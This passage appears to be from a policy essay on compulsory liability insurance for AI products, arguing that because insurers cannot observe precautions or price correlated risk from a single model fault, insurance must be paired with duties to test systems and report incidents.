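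Compulsory insurance encourages a precaution only if the insurer can tell that the firm has taken it. Insurers also have little history for estimating the risk, and one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. They might charge so much that useful products disappeared, or so little that a single bad update bankrupted them. Compulsory insurance therefore needs to be combined with product duties to test systems and report incidents, which would supply the data insurers need to set prices.
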